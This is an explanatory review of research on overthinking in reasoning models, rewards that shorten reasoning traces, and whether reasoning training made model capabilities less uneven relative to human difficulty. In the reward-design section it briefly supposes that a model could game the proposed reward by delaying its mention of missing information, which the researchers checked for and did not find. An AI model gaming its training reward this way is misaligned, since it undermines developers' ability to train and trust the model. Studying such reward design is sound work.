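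Fan and colleagues suspect that overthinking begins with weak limits on length during reinforcement learning and then spreads when developers train other models on the resulting traces. They tested only the spread, by training Qwen2.5-7B on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Qwen then wrote longer answers to ordinary word problems and pointed out missing numbers less often. But in most of those 50 responses, DeepSeek-R1 hadn't pointed out that variables were undefined, so it isn't surprising that Qwen learned to do the same. The test doesn't show why DeepSeek-R1 behaved that way.

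The rewards used to train the best closed models are unknown. o1's good results on questions with missing numbers could come from a length penalty, unanswerable questions in its training, or something else.

### What reduces overthinking?

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. This let them compare three rewards. One depended only on whether the model responded correctly, which for an unanswerable question meant not answering it. Another also subtracted a penalty for length. Their own reward penalises only the reasoning that comes after the model has noticed a gap:

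r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10, ends its trace at sentence 40 and responds correctly, its reward is 0.625. If the trace ends at sentence 12 instead, the reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning missing information later, but the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

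| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Correct response only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 |
| Correct response and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward | 591 | 689 | −3 |

All three rewards made the models better at recognising unanswerable questions. The researchers give the average gain as 14.7% in one place and 17.5 points in another. Rewarding only correct responses improved the models but left their traces nearly as long as before, so long thinking can't be the main reason that these models answered unanswerable questions. What the training rewarded matters more. The simple length penalty reduced token use the most, but it also reduced accuracy the most on questions that did have answers.

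Another approach is to train a model to choose whether to think, as was done with the open model DualMind-VLM. In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, it wrote traces about half as long as those of VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more, and was almost as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%). Harmful overthinking was also somewhat rarer (8.6% against 11.1%). But these are two different models, so the choice of when to think may not explain the whole difference.

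Models without such training are bad at deciding when to reason. In *When Thinking Fails*, Llama 3 8B scored 59.0% on simple instructions when it always reasoned, and the same when it could choose whether to reason. A separate classifier, trained to predict when reasoning would help, raised the score to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model got by never reasoning.

Users can also choose a lower effort setting themselves, but the right choice depends on the model. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, low effort would save about 92% of Gemini 4 Neon's thinking tokens with no measurable loss. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it would save even more tokens but cut the score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%.

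## Did reasoning training make the capability profile less uneven?

"Less uneven" can mean that a model fails fewer easy questions, that its scores on easy and hard questions move closer together, or that its errors follow human difficulty more closely. These changes don't have to happen together. In this made-up example, two models each answer 100 questions that people find easy and 100 that people find hard:

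| | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Share of all errors that are on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| New model | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The new model fails half as many easy questions as the old one, and its scores on easy and hard questions are now the same. But a question's difficulty, which helped predict the old model's errors, doesn't help predict the new model's. People do badly on the hard questions, so the new model's lead over them is much larger there than on the easy ones. The new model could therefore score as more jagged than the old one on the index of Morris and colleagues, which measures how much a model's lead over the average person varies between tasks.

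### Errors and human difficulty before o1

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) described a similar change in Nature in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1. The study tested 32 earlier models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and edits to short texts.

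For most tasks, the researchers estimated difficulty from a feature of the question, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They used a survey to convert these features into the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18 on this scale, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97.

All the models did worse on questions that humans find harder, so human difficulty helped predict their errors. But there was almost no range of easy questions that the models answered without mistakes. The main exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

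Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in two versions, one before and one after training to follow instructions. The trained versions were right more often and less sensitive to the wording of a question, but their errors followed human difficulty less closely. The paper's title calls the newer models "less reliable" because they seldom declined to answer, so they gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

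None of the 32 models was a reasoning model, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tried o1-preview and o1-mini in an online document of further examples. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs three m's, instead of "yummy". The researchers looked for such contrasts and gave only a few for each model, so the examples show that the problem still existed in o1 but not how common it was.

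### A school exam with half a million test takers

Much better human data comes from South Korea's college entrance exam, which roughly half a million students take each year. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 of its mathematics questions together with the share of students who got each one wrong. They tested a wide range of models in two settings. In one, the models had to give only the final answer, usually with thinking off. In the other, they could reason first. These are the average scores:

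| Share of students who got the question wrong | Accuracy, answer only (%) | Accuracy, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 45.7 | 83.0 |
| 51–75% | 32.5 | 69.7 |
| 76–100% | 25.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning cut the error rate on the easiest group of questions from 54.3% to 17.0%, but the gap between the easiest and hardest groups grew slightly, from 20.4 to 24.4 percentage points. The error rate on the hardest group was 1.4 times that on the easiest without reasoning and 2.4 times with it.

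By that measure, the models' errors became more like those of students, but a different measure in the same study suggests the opposite. The students' error rate explained 27% of the question-to-question variation in models' average accuracy without reasoning and 18% with it. Both results can be true if differences between questions within each group grew more than differences between groups. Someone who knows how students did can therefore predict a model's average on a large set of questions, but can't predict very well which individual questions it will miss.

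Park and colleagues also fitted a straight line for each model:

model's error rate = a + s × students' error rate

A slope s of 1 means that the model's error rate rises by the same amount as the students'. Reasoning raised the slope from 0.44 to 0.88 for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B and lowered it from 0.74 to 0.14 for GPT-5.1. A model that is almost always right has a nearly flat line whichever few problems it gets wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got about 98% right and had a slope of 0.01. GPT-5.1's lower slope therefore doesn't show that its errors became unrelated to human difficulty.

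Some of the published values must also be wrong. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the fitted line starts at −9.4% and predicts an error rate of at most 4.6%, even on a question that every student missed. A fitted line has to pass through the average, but the same paper reports an overall error rate of 6.8% for the model at high effort.

The paper's own measure, Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, has another weakness. Let H be the share of hard questions on which the model does worse than the students, and E the same share for easy questions. Then

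DRG = (H without reasoning − H with reasoning) − (E without reasoning − E with reasoning)

The DRG depends on where a model started as well as where it ended. If reasoning lowers H from 90% to 10% and E from 60% to 10%, the DRG is 80 − 50 = 30 points. A second model that goes from 60% to 10% on both has a DRG of zero, although the two models now do equally well in each group. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had almost the same accuracy (94.1% and 93.2%) but DRGs of −4 and +18. They concluded that such models distribute their failures in opposite ways, but the DRG can't show this on its own.

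The exam is also far from trivial. The Korean broadcaster that publishes the error rates leaves out the easiest questions, so an "easy" question here may be one that nearly half of the students missed.

### The same model before and after reasoning training

Most of Park and colleagues' comparisons change a setting rather than the training. A model with thinking switched off has still had reasoning training, so these comparisons can't show what that training did.

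Eight pairs of models in the study allow a closer comparison, because the developer released an "Instruct" and a "Thinking" version of the same size. Even when the Instruct version could write out its steps, the Thinking version scored higher in all eight pairs, by 5.9 to 18.3 points. For two of the pairs, the paper also gives results on the 23 questions that at least 93% of students missed. In the pair with 8 billion parameters, the Thinking version solved nine of them and the Instruct version six. In the pair with 32 billion, it was the other way round. This is too little data to tell whether the gains were larger on easy or hard questions. The two versions in each pair may also differ in more than reasoning training.

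In earlier sections, comparisons of closely related models gave mixed results on easy questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on variants of the problem about Alice's siblings, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash on altered puzzles. The gains on hard mathematics were large. These results suggest that reasoning training improved performance on hard problems more reliably than on easy ones, but they come from different tests, so we can't directly compare the sizes of the gains.

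In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) report a result that seems to show that reasoning training makes models' errors more human. They used a study in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short programs, some of which had misleading names or a scrambled order of execution. Across these tasks, the rank correlation between model accuracy and student accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for four reasoning models and 0.02 to 0.10 for three models without reasoning training. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the tasks by accuracy gave the same order for the model and the students, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

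The difference is clear, but the models come from different companies, range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and include no two versions of the same model. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, yet it got at most 6% of the tasks right at any level of difficulty. A model that solves only a handful of the simplest tasks can correlate well with people without being reliable at anything. The students got only about 40% of the unaltered programs right, so the problems were not trivial for them.

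Comparisons across model generations are even harder to interpret. o1-preview and GPT-6.2 Astra are two years apart, and OpenAI doesn't disclose their sizes or training data. More of the published questions could also have entered the training data of later models. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests one model before and after reasoning training on the same easy and hard questions, with a measured human score for each question.

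### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Humanity's First Exam provides the most detailed comparison on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models had trouble with different kinds of question. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic seeds, at 76%, and most accurate on seeds about pictures, at 84%. The 18 models did best on the mathematical ones, at 98%, and worst on pictures, at 83%.

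The reversal also appeared across the 19 subcategories with at least five seeds, where human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

The way the researchers chose the questions probably explains part of this. At least one model had to get each seed question wrong. Where models are weak, such as in counting objects, a writer can meet this requirement with a picture that hardly anyone would misread. Where models are strong, such as in logic, the writer needs a longer or more fiddly question, which more people will also get wrong. This selection could produce a negative correlation even if people and models found the same everyday questions hard.

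Another difference is that people attempted all 315 candidate seeds, while the model scores cover only the 136 that survived the review. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare the order of the categories rather than the scores. They add that the five models used to select the seeds show the same order across all 315. This makes the difference less worrying but doesn't remove the effect of selection.

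More surprisingly, models were right less often on seeds that all four people had solved (89%) than on seeds that only three had solved (93%). The same was true for pictures, spatial questions, and reasoning and language. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that everyone solved.

But four people are too few to separate easy questions from slightly harder ones. If each person had a 90% chance of solving any given question, all four would solve it 66% of the time (0.9^4) and exactly three would solve it 29% of the time (4 × 0.9^3 × 0.1). All four people would then have solved about 69% of the questions that passed the test. The actual figure was 63%. The two groups could therefore consist largely of equally easy questions, so we shouldn't expect the split to predict much about models. The result does show that a model may still fail a question that all four people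 solved.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) also found no reliable link in a different task, marking short school answers. Models were no better at marking the questions on which human markers agreed. But markers can disagree because a question or marking guide is vague, so their disagreement is only a rough measure of difficulty.

### Is human difficulty an arbitrary yardstick?

If human performance defines what counts as easy, people will look even by definition, and any system that works differently will look jagged. In Morris and colleagues' index, a person who is exactly average at every task scores zero on each one and so has zero jaggedness. If GPT-6.2 Astra were the yardstick, people would look jagged, since they can count keys on a ring but struggle with logic puzzles that the model solves easily.

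What people find easy also depends on what they happen to know. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) reports that all 30 open models correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental township in India, but only four correctly said what is on the pin a merchant gives Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. Someone who has seen the film would find the second question much easier, but it's hard to see why difficulty should be judged by what someone who has seen the film finds easy.

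People's abilities are also more uneven than the comparison suggests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models everyday problems about cause and effect, then changed one word so that the right answer changed. The same changes caused similar errors in both groups, and people's accuracy was relatively low. The paper considers the possibility that some participants used a language model to answer, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. An individual person would also have a jaggedness well above zero on the index, because individuals aren't average at everything. A fairer comparison would be between a model's jaggedness and that of individual people.

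The objection is a good reason not to treat jaggedness as proof that models are unintelligent. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on comparing models with people. Bhatia trained a small model that failed on a 15 puzzle requiring fewer moves than the ones it solved. GPT-4's accuracy on the Alice problem varied widely between versions that differed only in the small numbers they used.

Human difficulty also matters because people use it to decide what to delegate. Someone who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will trust it to add 3,913 and 92. If it then gets the smaller sum wrong, as in this example from Zhou and colleagues, it doesn't matter to the user whether another measure of difficulty would have ranked the sums differently.

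### Is jaggedness shrinking?

Reasoning training may have made the profile less uneven, because models have improved where they were weakest. The best models of late 2026 score more than twice as high on SimpleBench as o1-preview did, and most of the models in Kelly and colleagues' main results made fewer errors on easy questions than people. A model that answers nearly all the easy and hard questions correctly can be only slightly uneven on those questions.

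Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* attributes part of the rise to reasoning training. The company tested older and newer models on 225 questions and reports an improvement of about 30% from reasoning models, perhaps because they can check their work before answering. The expected answer to one question, "Where does Thanksgiving come before Christmas?", is "on the calendar". o3-mini gave the answer to an older riddle, "in the dictionary", even though Christmas comes first in the alphabet. At high effort, it thought for 49 seconds instead of 34 and answered correctly.

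This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The article doesn't list the models' scores, and the newer models differ from the older ones in more than reasoning. It also defines "easy" generously, counting any question that the company expects at least 10% of high-school students to solve with a pen, unlimited paper and an hour, although most of the questions are easier than that.

Salesforce expects reasoning to reduce jaggedness somewhat but thinks the most advanced abilities are improving faster than performance on simple tasks, which is the main argument that jaggedness will persist. Kelly and colleagues call the floor "a moving target" because, as models improve, people will come to expect reliable answers to questions that are difficult today, and will notice new failures that look absurd next to what the models can do by then. Kelly and colleagues also cite research on AI agents in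 which consistency between runs improved more slowly than accuracy.

More thinking can help a model on problems people find hard without clearly helping on those they find easy. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. Higher thinking effort raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but brought no clear gain on the easiest third.

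The two sides partly measure different things. Accuracy on a fixed set of easy questions can't go above 100%, while the list of hard problems that models can solve has no obvious limit. So the gap between a model's best achievement and its silliest mistake can keep growing even as silly mistakes become rarer. There is strong evidence that they have become rarer, but much weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from reasoning training.

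There is also little evidence that the remaining mistakes have become easier to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a simple mathematical picture of why they might not. Imagine tasks arranged along a line. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random with an average density of λ, and has to guess in between. The truth between two known points wanders like a random walk. If the points are a distance L apart, the uncertainty (variance) at a distance x from one of them is

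σ² × x(L − x) / L

where σ² measures how quickly the truth changes. The uncertainty is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. Users can't see where the points are, so they can't tell whether their own task is next to one or in the middle of a gap.

Doubling λ halves the average gap, which also halves the typical uncertainty. But the gaps are still random, and about 5% of them (e^−3) are more than three times as long as the average, whatever the value of λ. Under these assumptions, an AI that knows more makes smaller errors everywhere, but its weakest spots are still as much worse than its typical ones, in proportion, as before.

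Real developers can train directly on a failure once it becomes famous, as the strawberry question did, instead of choosing what to teach at random. Public failures may therefore disappear faster than the theoretical model predicts, while obscure ones remain. This helps users, but it also means they hear less about the mistakes that are left.

### Where should a user expect mistakes?

Many people check the answers to hard questions and trust the rest. With the old model in the made-up example, they would catch 80 of 100 errors and miss 20. With the new model, they would catch 10 of 20 and miss 10. They end up with fewer undetected errors even though difficulty has become a worse guide to which answers are wrong. This holds only if they don't check less because the model is better. Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlooked wrong answers even to difficult questions.

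The kind of task is a better guide to whether a model will fail than how easy the task feels to people. Current models make far more mistakes on pictures than on text, and they miscount identical items, a task people find easy. For factual questions, the topic matters. In a small comparison by Mosolova and Seddah, people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but models that were weak on a topic did about equally badly at every level. The researchers scored these models without letting them write any reasoning, so the pattern may differ for reasoning models.

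Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty probably won't help much. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating what students find hard. Their estimates instead became more similar to one another, and the models were poor at identifying their own limitations.

An unusually long reasoning trace is a somewhat better warning. On the Korean exam, models wrote about 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point of students who had failed a question. Le and colleagues found that models most often got the programs with the longest traces wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that people tend to misread, but it also produced rambling traces for ordinary ones. A short trace does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model that misreads a picture may not detect the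 error.

The most dependable approach is for users to test the model on examples of their own work, but a few successes are weak evidence. A model that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of getting all 30 of 30 randomly chosen examples right (0.9^30), so a perfect score on 30 examples is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 examples without a mistake.
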